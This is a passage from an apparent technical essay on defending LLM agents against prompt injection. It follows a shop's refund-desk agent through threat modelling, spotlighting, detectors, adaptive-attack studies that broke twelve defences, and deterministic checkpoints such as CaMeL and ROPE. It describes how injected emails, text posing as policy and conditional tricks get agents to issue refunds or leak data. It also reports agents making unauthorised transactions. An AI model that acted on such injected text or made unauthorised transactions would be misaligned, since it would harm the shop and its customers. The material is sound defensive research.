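An analyst using MAESTRO lists the threats at each layer and then looks for threats that cross layers. The £600 refund would appear at layer 7 as manipulation of the agent's goal and misuse of its tool. Hostile text hidden in a customer record would appear at layer 2. Each entry therefore shows where in the system the problem arises, which helps a large organisation decide who should deal with it, but it shows less clearly which security property has failed.

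Layers do not settle arguments about classification either. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, a guide from the security firm Bishop Fox, applies both STRIDE and MAESTRO to an agent that books flights. In one threat, an airline's server returns a response with an instruction to skip the approval steps, and the guide puts this at layer 7. It discusses the agent's excessive access to approval data at layer 6 in one place and at layer 4 in another, where it also classes the problem as data tampering under STRIDE. It advises using both frameworks without getting bogged down in either.

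Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, objects to examining components one at a time. His example is EchoLeak, a critical flaw in Microsoft Copilot that an attacker could exploit without the victim clicking anything. He imagines a reviewer who checks such an assistant part by part. The mailbox requires authentication, the retrieval system filters its inputs, access to the model is restricted, and the tools have permission checks, so each part passes. The attack still succeeds because hostile text biases what the assistant retrieves, the retrieved text changes its plan, and the new plan leads to tool calls that together leak data.

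The imagined review does not use STRIDE very well. It passes the retrieval system because there is "no direct trust in retrieved content", but the attack works because the model acts on that content. A reviewer who asked what an outsider could change in the prompt would have found the problem. Schneider is right, however, that a list of separate findings does not show how one leads to another. He recommends tracing each attack through five zones (inputs, planning, tools, memory and communication between agents), then drawing the most dangerous paths as attack trees, which are diagrams of the steps an attacker must combine and the controls that could block each one. For the shop, he would record the whole path from the email through the prompt and the refund call to the payment. He presents this as an addition to traditional threat modelling.

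### One cause, several consequences

The label matters mainly because of the controls it suggests. A team that classifies injection as tampering will look for ways to protect the integrity of the input, such as labelling text by its origin, filtering it or keeping some sources out of the prompt altogether. If the team classifies it as elevation of privilege, it will look for ways to limit authority. It might give the refund tool credentials that work only for the sender's own orders, or require an employee's approval above a certain amount. Kumar's main control against injection also limits authority, through a fixed rule that forbids any state-changing action triggered by untrusted outside content, regardless of its wording.

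Either approach is incomplete on its own. If the shop only filters emails, an attacker whose email gets through has full use of the refund tool. If it only limits refunds, injected text can still alter the agent's replies or its notes on customers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says more generally that filters treat the symptom and limits on authority treat only part of the cause.

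A workable rule is to give the injection one primary category, tampering, and to record each consequence as a separate threat linked to it. Separate records are useful because one piece of text can have consequences in several categories, as the entries for the support desk show. Tampering is the primary category because the injected text is what the attacker contributes. The agent's excessive authority is arguably just as much a cause, since the refund needs both the email and the authority, but that authority is part of the shop's design.

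| Entry | Where | Category | Threat | Controls to consider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Email text entering the prompt | Tampering | A customer's paragraph acts as a refund rule | Provenance labels, restrictions on what enters the prompt |
| Consequence | Refund tool | Elevation of privilege | The customer obtains a refund that only the shop may grant | Narrower credentials, limits by order and amount |
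| Consequence | Lookup and reply tools | Information disclosure | The agent emails one customer's record to another | Lookups restricted to the sender's own record |
| Consequence | Customer notes, if the shop adds memory | Tampering | A false exemption affects later requests | Restrictions on what the program saves |
| Consequence | Action log | Repudiation | The shop cannot show which email led to a refund | A log that links each tool call to the text in the prompt |

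Tampering appears twice because the attacker's text can change stored data as well as the prompt. CLAWAUDIT (Zhang et al.) also splits tampering in two.

The links let a reader follow the attack from the email to each result, which is much of what Schneider finds missing from a component-by-component review. They also make the model easier to revise. If the shop withdrew the refund tool, it could close the entry for unauthorised refunds but would have to keep the entry for the prompt, because the same email could still change what the agent writes to customers.

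## Defences that rely on the model following instructions

The easiest control to add against the coffee-machine owner's email is another sentence in the system prompt, telling the model to ignore any refund rule in a customer's message. This requires no code changes. It is an instruction-following defence, which works only if the model keeps to its own instructions when other text contradicts them. Microsoft, describing how it protects its own products, calls such measures probabilistic because they make an attack less likely to succeed but may miss some instances. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack will fail, even in a system that contains a model. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences, but they aren't always possible. For example, nobody yet knows how to detect indirect prompt injection deterministically.

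### Prompts, marks, training and detectors

A hardened system prompt is one that the developer has worded to leave less room for injection. It relies on the model giving the developer's instructions more weight than the attacker's, although both reach it in the same run of text. A written rule can have a large effect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, run with and without a written policy on when the model must stop and ask the user for approval. The policy cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. The difficulty in these tests came mainly from ambiguity, so they are better evidence about confused models than about models that an attacker is trying to mislead.

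Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can recognise it as data. A team that included several Microsoft researchers proposed three modes of it in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). In delimiting mode, the agent program puts a random string before and after each email and tells the model never to obey anything in between. The string has to be random because an attacker who knew it could write the closing mark himself, making the rest of his email appear to be outside the marks. Datamarking puts a special character between all the words, so that every part of a long email carries the mark. Encoding converts the whole email into a scheme such as base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Plain English in the prompt then comes only from the shop, but the model has to decode the email correctly to answer it.

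Ordinary software adds the marks based on where each email came from, so the marks themselves are reliable. But nothing outside the model acts on them, so the defence depends on the model recognising the mark and following the rule about it. The 2024 paper reported that spotlighting significantly reduced attack success, but that result is now out of date because both the models and the attacks have changed.

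Developers can also train the model to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt ranks above the user's messages and third-party content ranks lowest. Training rewards the model for following the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. The shop's agent program should therefore insert the customer's email as third-party content, because inserting it as a user's message would give the customer a user's authority. The hierarchy applies only when instructions conflict, so it should help with the 30-day limit, which the system prompt states. But if the shop's rules don't mention sending a more expensive machine as a replacement, a request for one doesn't conflict with them.

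Most current training of this kind uses attacks generated by software. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated red-teamer, a model that attacks other models to find their weaknesses, and OpenAI uses its attacks to harden new releases. The approach assumes that later attacks will resemble the ones in training. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment that shows how this can go wrong. Researchers in Canada, China and Sweden ran two published attack tools against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. One produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11.

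The researchers think the larger collection contained more rewordings of the same few tricks. Forty tasks is a small sample, and they had picked tasks on which simple attacks already worked. But the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups they tried, so the number of attacks a vendor has trained against is a poor guide to how well the model will resist a new one.

A detector is a second model that reads outside text and classifies it as safe or hostile. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages. When it flags something, the application has to block the prompt or take some other action. Although a detector doesn't require the agent's model to follow instructions, it belongs in this section because a model still makes the decision by reading the attacker's words. If the detector misses a hostile text, the only defence left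 is the agent's model following its instructions.

Detectors rely on hostile text looking different from ordinary text. The coffee-machine owner's paragraph imitates an internal notice and looks much like a real one about refunds. A stricter detector would catch more such paragraphs, but it would also flag more innocent emails. Even when the detector is right, blocking can keep the agent from doing its job. In the same set of experiments, a detector called PromptGuard discarded each flagged email or document, along with any information the agent needed from it. Under one attack, the agent it protected completed only 16.19% of its users' real tasks. At the shop, a customer whose email was flagged would get no answer to a question about descaling.

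### What "instruction-following depth" can mean

"Instruction-following depth" describes how firmly a model keeps to higher-priority instructions when it reads conflicting text. It is not a standard measure, and could reasonably mean the share of hostile texts that a model resists at the first attempt, how much an attacker has to rewrite a text before it works, or how well the model keeps to its instructions late in a long task, after it has read dozens of tool results.

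A single "depth" may not describe a model, because a model can do well on one of these and badly on another, and its results also depend on the setting. VentureBeat reported figures for two settings from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt.

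Tests measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. This rate means little unless readers also know the test setting, how many attempts the attacker had, and whether the attacker could learn from failures.

### The effect of repeated attempts

Sending an email costs almost nothing, so an attacker whose first message fails can send another. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of how the others turned out. All *k* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

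1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a defence stops 99% of attempts (*p* = 1%), the chance that at least one of 100 attempts (*k* = 100) succeeds is about 63%, since 0.99^100 is about 0.37.

| Chance per attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 3% | 18% | 86% |

In practice, the attempts are rarely independent. If one support desk in a hundred follows any injected instruction and the other ninety-nine never do, the average chance of success is 1% after one attempt and still 1% after a thousand, because repeated attempts never work on the ninety-nine. More generally, if *p* varies between targets, the average chance of success after *k* attempts is lower than the formula gives for the average *p*.

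Prompt injection succeeds more often when the attacker can retry. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If attempts were independent, the single-attempt rate would imply about 38% for ten, which is close, and 99% for a hundred, which is far too high. Some test scenarios evidently resisted nearly every attempt.

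An adaptive attacker, one who changes the attack in response to the defence, pushes the other way. If the probability of success differs between attempts, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₖ)

and someone who learns from each failure can make the later probabilities larger than the first. A prediction based on the first-attempt rate is then too low.

The study that compared the two attack tools also tested this. It introduced PIPETTE, a training method that rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques. Off-the-shelf attacks on two small models trained this way succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. Rewriting clearly helped, although these tasks were also harder to defend. But 10% is well below the 71% that the formula would give for 250 independent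 attempts at 0.5% each, so on most of these tasks the models probably resisted whatever the attacker wrote.

The shop may not see the failed attempts. Zou says in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15–50% of attacks found on one model also work on others. The coffee-machine owner could set up a similar agent, test his email on it, and send the shop only the version that worked. The failed tool calls that David C hopes to find in the shop's log would then be in the attacker's log. The attacker can also reuse a successful email on another order, so successes are likely to come in clusters.

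### The Attacker Moves Second

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence on adaptive attackers. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, objected to the usual way of testing defences. A defence's inventors usually test it against a fixed list of known attacks, or against a generic attack program with little computing power. A defence can pass such a test because it is tailored to the attacks on the list. Nasr and colleagues instead assumed, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power.

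All their attacks follow one loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores how close each comes to the goal, selects the best and updates the method for the next round. They ran this loop in four ways:

- A gradient-based attack uses the model's internal calculations to decide which tokens to change.
- A reinforcement-learning attack trains one language model to write attacks on another. In each session it makes five attempts at a target, with the target's response and a score after each.
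- A search attack keeps a pool of promising texts and has a language model produce variations on them, much as a breeder selects plants.
- Human contestants, more than 500 of them, competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it processed their text.

The researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work against each of 12 published defences. Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. The rest deal with prompt injection.

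| Defence | How it works | Success of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text with delimiters and instructs the model how to treat it | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised against known jailbreaks | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
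| StruQ | Trains the model against injected text | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injected text, including in agent tasks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect hostile text with a separate model | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Detects hostile text with a separate model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
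| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. MetaSecAlign's was 2% on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated agent tasks. When Nasr and colleagues ran AgentDojo's own fixed attacks against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, they measured rates as low as 1%. The adaptive tests kept the same defences and changed only the attacker.

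Prompt sandwiching reminds the model of the user's task, so the search attack produced text that presented the malicious action as a necessary step in that task. The attacks on the trained models often imitated a system prompt. Many texts that got past the detectors read like ordinary office policy, with no obvious attempt to override anything. The attack on MELON added a condition so that the hostile instruction applied during the real task but not during the harmless second run.

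These percentages are the share of test cases in which the attacker eventually found a working text after a long search, so the 96% is not comparable with a 4.7% success rate for single attempts. The search attack also received the detectors' confidence scores, which a stranger writing to the shop would not see. The test used spotlighting with delimiters, so the result may not apply to spotlighting with encoding. Each defence had its own test conditions, and Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these figures. On AgentDojo, they used 80 cases from the messaging, travel and office tasks. They left out the banking tasks, which are the closest to a refund desk, because they considered them less realistic for today's agents.

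Human contestants defeated every challenge, with 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching. In a comparison on a subset of cases, the search attack succeeded in 69% and the contestants, taken together, in all of them. Results from automated attacks therefore probably understate what a determined person can do, at least when that person can watch the agent work.

Nasr and colleagues still see a use for detectors, which are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. But the attacks still got through when several detectors worked together. In their view, a test can never prove that a defence is robust, and the best possible result is that a serious attempt to break it fails.

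### Rates for current models

Models have improved a good deal since those experiments, and developers now test them against attacks written by people. Many of these attacks come from Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI systems. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes one of these competitions, in which 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, trying to hijack an agent without its user noticing. The attackers succeeded at least once against every model. The full paper (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes for AI testing.

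Gray Swan compiles attacks from its competitions into a benchmark, and model developers quote the results in their system cards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the figures for Claude Opus 5. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the newest results come from Gray Swan's public tracker. Another VentureBeat article reports an adaptive test of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8.

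| Model | Attacks | Attempts | Success rate | Does the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.2% | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions | 15 | 8.5% | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect attacks from OpenAI's GPT-Red tests | 1, on average | 0.21% | An automated attacker writes them, and OpenAI trained Astra with the same approach |
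| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 2.3% | No |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 94.3% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Automated attacker in a coding environment | 1 | 7.03%, or 2.09% with added safeguards | Yes |

The Gray Swan benchmark uses attacks that people wrote and revised against the models in a competition. Its fifteen attempts are therefore fifteen existing texts, which are not revised in response to the model under test. For Claude Opus 4.8, the success rate for a single attempt was 0.5% on this benchmark and 7.03% against the adaptive attacker, about fourteen times as high. The two tests also used different tasks, so adaptation may explain only part of the difference.

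Small differences between models' scores in different system cards don't mean much either. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time in Anthropic's comparison and 27.0% in OpenAI's, though both companies used Gray Swan attacks. The selection of attacks or the model's settings probably differed. Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% come from those two cards, so Opus 5 is likely more resistant, but the ratio between them is uncertain. The gap between either model and Nemotron, an open model from Nvidia, is far too wide for such differences in testing to explain.

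OpenAI's internal figures look better than its external ones but may be a less reliable forecast, because the GPT-Red tests measure resistance to an automated attacker and OpenAI used the same approach to train Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that the corresponding figures for GPT-5.6 Sol apply to OpenAI's test environments and are not the probability of a breach in a working product.

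In the most impressive result, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the ones an agent will meet, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3% per scenario, at the usual 95% confidence level. Attackers don't choose their scenarios at random, so even that figure applies only to conditions like those of the test.

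### An estimated frequency

Defenders can fairly reply that the twelve broken defences are old and that newer models resist attacks better. On the same benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, and from 27.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. An attacker who once needed a few emails may now need hundreds, which takes time and may attract attention. Training a model to resist attacks also doesn't have to make it complete fewer tasks. The version of Qwen3-4B trained with PIPETTE completed 64.95% of its tasks when not under attack, slightly more than the original's 61.86%.

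These defences also protect what the agent writes, which a check on actions can't easily judge. An injected paragraph might lead the shop's agent to tell a customer that the machine is safe to descale while plugged in. The resulting tool call is an ordinary reply to an ordinary address. Software can verify the recipient, but it has no simple way to recognise that the advice is dangerous. It couldn't recognise the false score in David C's CV example either. A model that resists injection may be the main protection for outputs like these.

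The shop should therefore use these defences and record the protection they provide as an estimated frequency. The rate measured for a hardened prompt or a spotlighting scheme applies only to one wording on one model, so the team has to measure it again when either changes. The rate for a trained hierarchy comes from the developer's system card and applies to the developer's tasks and attackers. A detector has two rates, one for the attacks it misses and one for the innocent emails it blocks, and lowering one usually raises the other. All of these figures can rise if somebody publishes a better attack, even if the shop changes nothing.

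A success rate also measures how often attacks succeed, not how much money they take. If the support desk runs on Opus 5, the team might report that attacks from a fixed collection succeeded in about 2% of scenarios within 15 attempts. It could not claim that refunds outside the 30-day limit are impossible, or that no refund will exceed a certain sum, because the refund tool still accepts any valid order number and any amount when a malicious email succeeds.

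## How a deterministic checkpoint decides

The shop can instead assume that a hostile email will sometimes change what the model outputs, and put ordinary code between that output and the tools. This code, called a checkpoint, allows or refuses each proposed tool call without using a model to decide.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of them would run programs they had written, so the system's designers had to assume that a program might be hostile. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended building such systems around a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be a table with a row for each user, a column for each resource,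 and the permitted operations (such as reading or writing) in the cells.

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

- The programs it checks cannot tamper with it.
- It runs on every access, without exception.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

He used these requirements to explain why GCOS III, an operating system of the time, was not secure. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that check for most of the work it did for the program. The operating system itself could not serve as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software contained 200,000–300,000 instructions, too many to test completely.

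In an LLM agent, the model takes the place of the possibly hostile program. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, is designed to block calls that violate the policy even if the agent proposes them deliberately. The agent may request actions, but it may not change the policy or issue approvals. At the shop, this means no tool can write to the policy file. The payment provider's credentials also have to move out of the agent program, so that every refund has to go through the checkpoint.

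A checkpoint where software dispatches tool calls can check only the actions that the agent declares, as *Kairos* (2026) points out. If an agent can write and run its own code, a script could contact the payment provider directly instead of requesting a refund through a tool call. *Kairos* therefore isolates the agent and monitors everything that enters or leaves. The support desk needs less isolation and monitoring because its agent has three fixed tools and cannot run code. Anderson made a similar exception in 1972 for query systems, which he thought could be secured on existing machines if users could only send queries.

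A permission stated in the prompt does not meet these requirements. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a system prompt that requires a signed token for high-risk calls. A model can ignore that rule, and three of the four tested attempted a forbidden call almost every time they read a forged record. When the software that runs the tools verified the token itself, it rejected every unauthorised call.

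### From a proposed call to a decision

The steps below are a simplified version of what most of these designs do.

```
function decide(proposed_call, task):
    try:
        call  = normalise(proposed_call)
        rules = permissions_for(task)

        if the tool is not in rules:                   result = REFUSE
        else if an argument breaks its rule:           result = REFUSE
        else if a provenance label is not acceptable:  result = REFUSE
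        else if the call needs human review:           result = ESCALATE
        else:                                          result = ALLOW

        write_log(task, call, result)
    on any error:
        result = REFUSE
    return result
```

Normalising turns the model's output into one standard form, with a tool name and typed arguments. "£50", "50.00" and "5000p" all become 5,000 pence, so an attacker can't get around a limit by writing the amount in an unusual way. An undated article from the technology publisher O'Reilly explains that the call has to be structured because only another language model could interpret a refund request written in free prose. The checkpoint would then depend on a model again.

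Normalising is harder for agents that use a command line, because one command can have many effects. *Tether* (2026) monitors what a command does to an isolated copy of the system and translates the command's operations into standard actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload". The policy then applies to those actions, however the command was written.

The tool must run the normalised call rather than the model's original text, or the code could check one amount and pay another. The monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) passes on only the arguments it has checked. It also rejects unknown tools and examines every value nested inside an argument.

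Looking up the task's permissions requires facts about the task, such as who sent an email. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) requires these facts to come from verified metadata or an explicit action by the user. If an email's body could set the field "recipient confirmed", an attacker could write the confirmation into the email.

When the checkpoint refuses a call, it has to tell the agent, or the agent may carry on as if the action had taken place. At the shop, the model might tell the coffee-machine owner that his £600 is on its way. The system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) returns an explanation with each refusal, which also gives the model a chance to propose a permitted action.

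Escalation is useful because the policy can't anticipate every legitimate request. *Kairos* observes that a monitor which can only allow or refuse actions will err towards blocking real work or letting attacks through, so its monitor can also hold an action until the matter is settled. At the shop, an employee would settle it. Relying on a person makes the outcome less predictable, since tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, as Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*.

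The employee's approval should also cover only the exact call they saw. *The Claws in Plain Sight* ties each approval to a cryptographic fingerprint of the complete call, so changing any argument cancels the approval. This prevents the attack in Kumar's threat model, where someone gets a harmless action approved and then runs a different one.

The checkpoint writes its log entry before the tool runs. If the log or the customer database is unavailable, it refuses the call. Some customers will then wait longer for a refund, but if errors let calls through, attackers would have a reason to cause errors.

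### Four kinds of check

Checkpoints differ mainly in how much information about each call they use. The table starts with the weakest check, and each row adds to the ones above it.

| Check | What the code compares | A call it refuses | A call it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool allow-list | The tool's name with a fixed list | A password reset, which is not the support desk's job | A refund of £600 |
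| Argument checks | Each value with a fixed limit | A refund of £600, if the limit is £50 | A lookup of another customer's record |
| Permissions bound to the task | Each value with the facts of this ticket | A lookup of another customer's record | A £40 refund on an order number planted in a delivery note |
| Data-flow rules | The origin of each value with the origins allowed for it | A refund on that planted order number | A £40 refund for a kettle that the sender falsely calls broken |

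An allow-list is stronger if the agent has to commit to its tools before it reads any outside content. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The assistant plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. Hostile text in a calendar entry can't add a third call, but it can still change the email's contents.

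O'Reilly's article illustrates argument checks with an agent that approves invoices. The agent's policy sets a maximum of $50,000, requires human approval above $10,000, and accepts only suppliers from an approved register. When the agent proposes to pay $1,200,000, the code rejects the call without contacting the payment system. The model may extract the amount from an email, but the code checks it against the balance in the company's own records.

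Some limits also depend on earlier calls. *Agenra* supports quotas, and an allowed call counts against its quota even if the tool fails or its result is unknown. This is the cautious choice for a limit on total refunds, because a refund that seems to have failed may still have gone through.

In *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), trusted code turns the user's request into a finite set of permissions for that task before a coding agent reads any files or tool output. Injected text can change what the agent proposes, but it can't add to that set. If the task needs a permission outside the set, the software may ask the user to approve that one addition. *ToolFence* (2026) similarly fixes permissions in advance, but it can refer an uncovered call to a second language model. That model is harder to manipulate because it receives the origins required for each argument and not the actual values,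 but the decision is no longer fully deterministic.

Data-flow rules rely on provenance labels that stay with a value as the program uses it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, write one such rule for payments as

**AG**(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

where **AG** means "at every point on every possible path through the program". Whenever the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may derive from untrusted data.

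*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) notes that a value loses its label once it enters a model's prompt, because the model's output does not record which words influenced it. A data-flow design therefore has to keep untrusted values away from the model that plans the actions, as CaMeL does, or re-establish their origin when the model proposes a call, as ROPE does.

A label also doesn't show whether a value is plausible. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance, instead checks whether each value is physically consistent with a calibrated model of the machine. *ConfGuard* notes that a system can use both kinds of check.

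### CaMeL

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning, 2025) is a Google DeepMind design that builds on Simon Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. Nikolaou and colleagues illustrate CaMeL with a program that finds Bob's email address in a chat channel and tells him about a meeting at 3 pm.

1. The *privileged model* reads the user's request, but nothing from the channel. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, with one line to read the channel, one to extract Bob's address and one to send the message.
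2. An interpreter runs the program. It fetches the channel's messages and stores them in a variable whose contents the privileged model never sees.
3. The interpreter passes the messages to a *quarantined model*, which has no tools, and asks it for an email address. It stores the answer with a label recording where the value came from and who may read it.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter calls the policy for that tool. The policy is a Python function that receives the proposed call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

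Hostile text posted in the channel can't add a line to the program, because the privileged model finished writing it before the channel was read. The text can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Bob's, so CaMeL adds labels to Willison's division that let a policy refuse any recipient whose address came from the channel. But the same policy would refuse Bob's real address, which came from the same messages.

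Benchmark results show this drawback. *ConfGuard* reports that CaMeL completes 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo. The older *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives 67%, and the two figures may come from different versions of the work. AgentDyn is a newer set of tasks in which the agent has to change its plan as it learns more. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that CaMeL completed none of them with any of four models. A program written before the agent has read anything is a poor fit for a request such as "follow the instructions in John's email".

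In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested systems in which several agents pass work to each other. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence and 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL. They had switched off the policies on arguments, so this result measures only the protection from the fixed program. They also built their own version of CaMeL for groups of agents. It reduced the number of tasks completed, but this reduction tended to shrink as the models became more capable. They expect the same of CaMeL itself. If so, results from older models overstate the reduction.

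Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL runs each policy only when the program reaches the relevant call, so a long task can fail at its last step. Their extension checks the whole program against the rules before any tool runs. If it finds a path that breaks a rule, it describes that path to the privileged model, which can repair the program.

### ROPE

Ma and colleagues published ROPE (Routed Origin Policy Enforcement) in August 2026. It lets the agent read outside content and change its plan. When the agent proposes a call, ROPE checks only where certain values came from.

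For each tool that changes something or sends data out, the developer lists in advance the *sensitive parameters*, the arguments through which an attacker could do harm, and gives each a default rule on where its value may come from. In the researchers' own tests, Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the list and rules, and the researchers reviewed them.

One of their test tasks shows the remaining steps. A user writes that Lily has emailed a link to a shared document, and asks the agent to download the document, summarise it and send Lily the summary.

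1. A *router*, which is a language model, reads the user's request and trusted account details such as the contact list, but no emails or tool results. It identifies Lily and the shared drive as the sources that the user has chosen to rely on. It can also replace a default rule that doesn't suit the task.
2. Software turns the router's answer into a policy, which stays fixed for the rest of the task.
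3. As the agent works, an *origin labeller* records where each piece of content came from. It uses the sender's verified address and never the wording, so an email from a stranger who claims to be Lily gets the stranger's label.
4. When the agent proposes to download the file or send the summary, a *verifier* compares each sensitive value with the sources that its rule accepts.

No language model takes part in the last two steps. The verifier allows a call to tool *f* at step *t* only if

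x_p ∈ Adm_t(π(f, p)) for every sensitive parameter *p*

where x_p is the proposed value, π(f, p) is the rule for that parameter in this task, and Adm_t is the set of values the rule accepts at that step. The set can grow as the agent reads more from accepted sources, which is how the agent can use a link it did not know about at the start.

The rules come from a short fixed list. Some accept values from the user's request alone, from the request and a named source, or from the request and the user's own records. Others allow only one fixed value, no value, or any value. A value must appear whole in an accepted source, so a trusted email that mentions notevil.com does not permit a call to evil.com.

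One set of tests includes a refund tool. By default, the order number passed to it must appear in the user's request or in the user's own records. The labeller marks an order number in the purchase history as trusted because the platform generated it, and the product description beside it as untrusted because a seller wrote it.

Ma and colleagues prove that rewording untrusted text can't change the verifier's decision on a given value. They also prove that a value found only in text an attacker can write never reaches a parameter whose rule requires a trusted source. They assume that the platform's records of origin are correct, that attackers can't write to the trusted fields, and that the developer's table lists every sensitive parameter, since any parameter left out has no protection.

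On AgentDyn, 0.2–0.3% of attacks succeeded against ROPE across four models. Without an attack, agents using ROPE completed 21.7–45.0% of their tasks, compared with 36.7–65.0% for the same agents without a defence. Depending on the model, they completed 59–84% as many tasks as they did without ROPE. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded more often, at 3.7–4.6%, mainly where the harm lay in the text of a message rather than in a value whose origin could be checked.

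Much of the agent's lost ability comes from tasks that need a value only an outsider can supply. In one test, a user asks the agent to pay an electricity bill, and the account to pay appears only in the bill. ROPE refuses the payment because an attacker could have written that account number. In tests without attacks, this problem accounted for 83 of the 96 failed tasks in which ROPE had refused a call.

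These figures may favour ROPE, because three of its five designers also helped create AgentDyn, whose changing tasks suit ROPE better than designs with a fixed plan. The completion rates are also probably out of date, because the agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are well behind today's.

ROPE's verifier always gives the same answer under the same policy, but the router, a language model, helps write that policy, so the system is not deterministic from end to end. When Ma and colleagues replaced Opus 4.8 with Gemini 3 Flash as the router, it loosened 67 default rules, compared with two under Opus, and the attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 5.8%. Ignoring every change that loosened a default reduced the rate to zero, but the agent then completed at most 18.3% of its tasks with any of the cheaper routers, compared with 36.7% under Opus.

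### Text filters and action checks

People use the word "filter" for two different kinds of code. One scans text for known signs of injection before the model receives it. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) describes an example that searches for familiar attack templates, suspicious encodings and attempts to override the system prompt, then rejects or cleans the text. The other is a checkpoint, which evaluates the action rather than the text.

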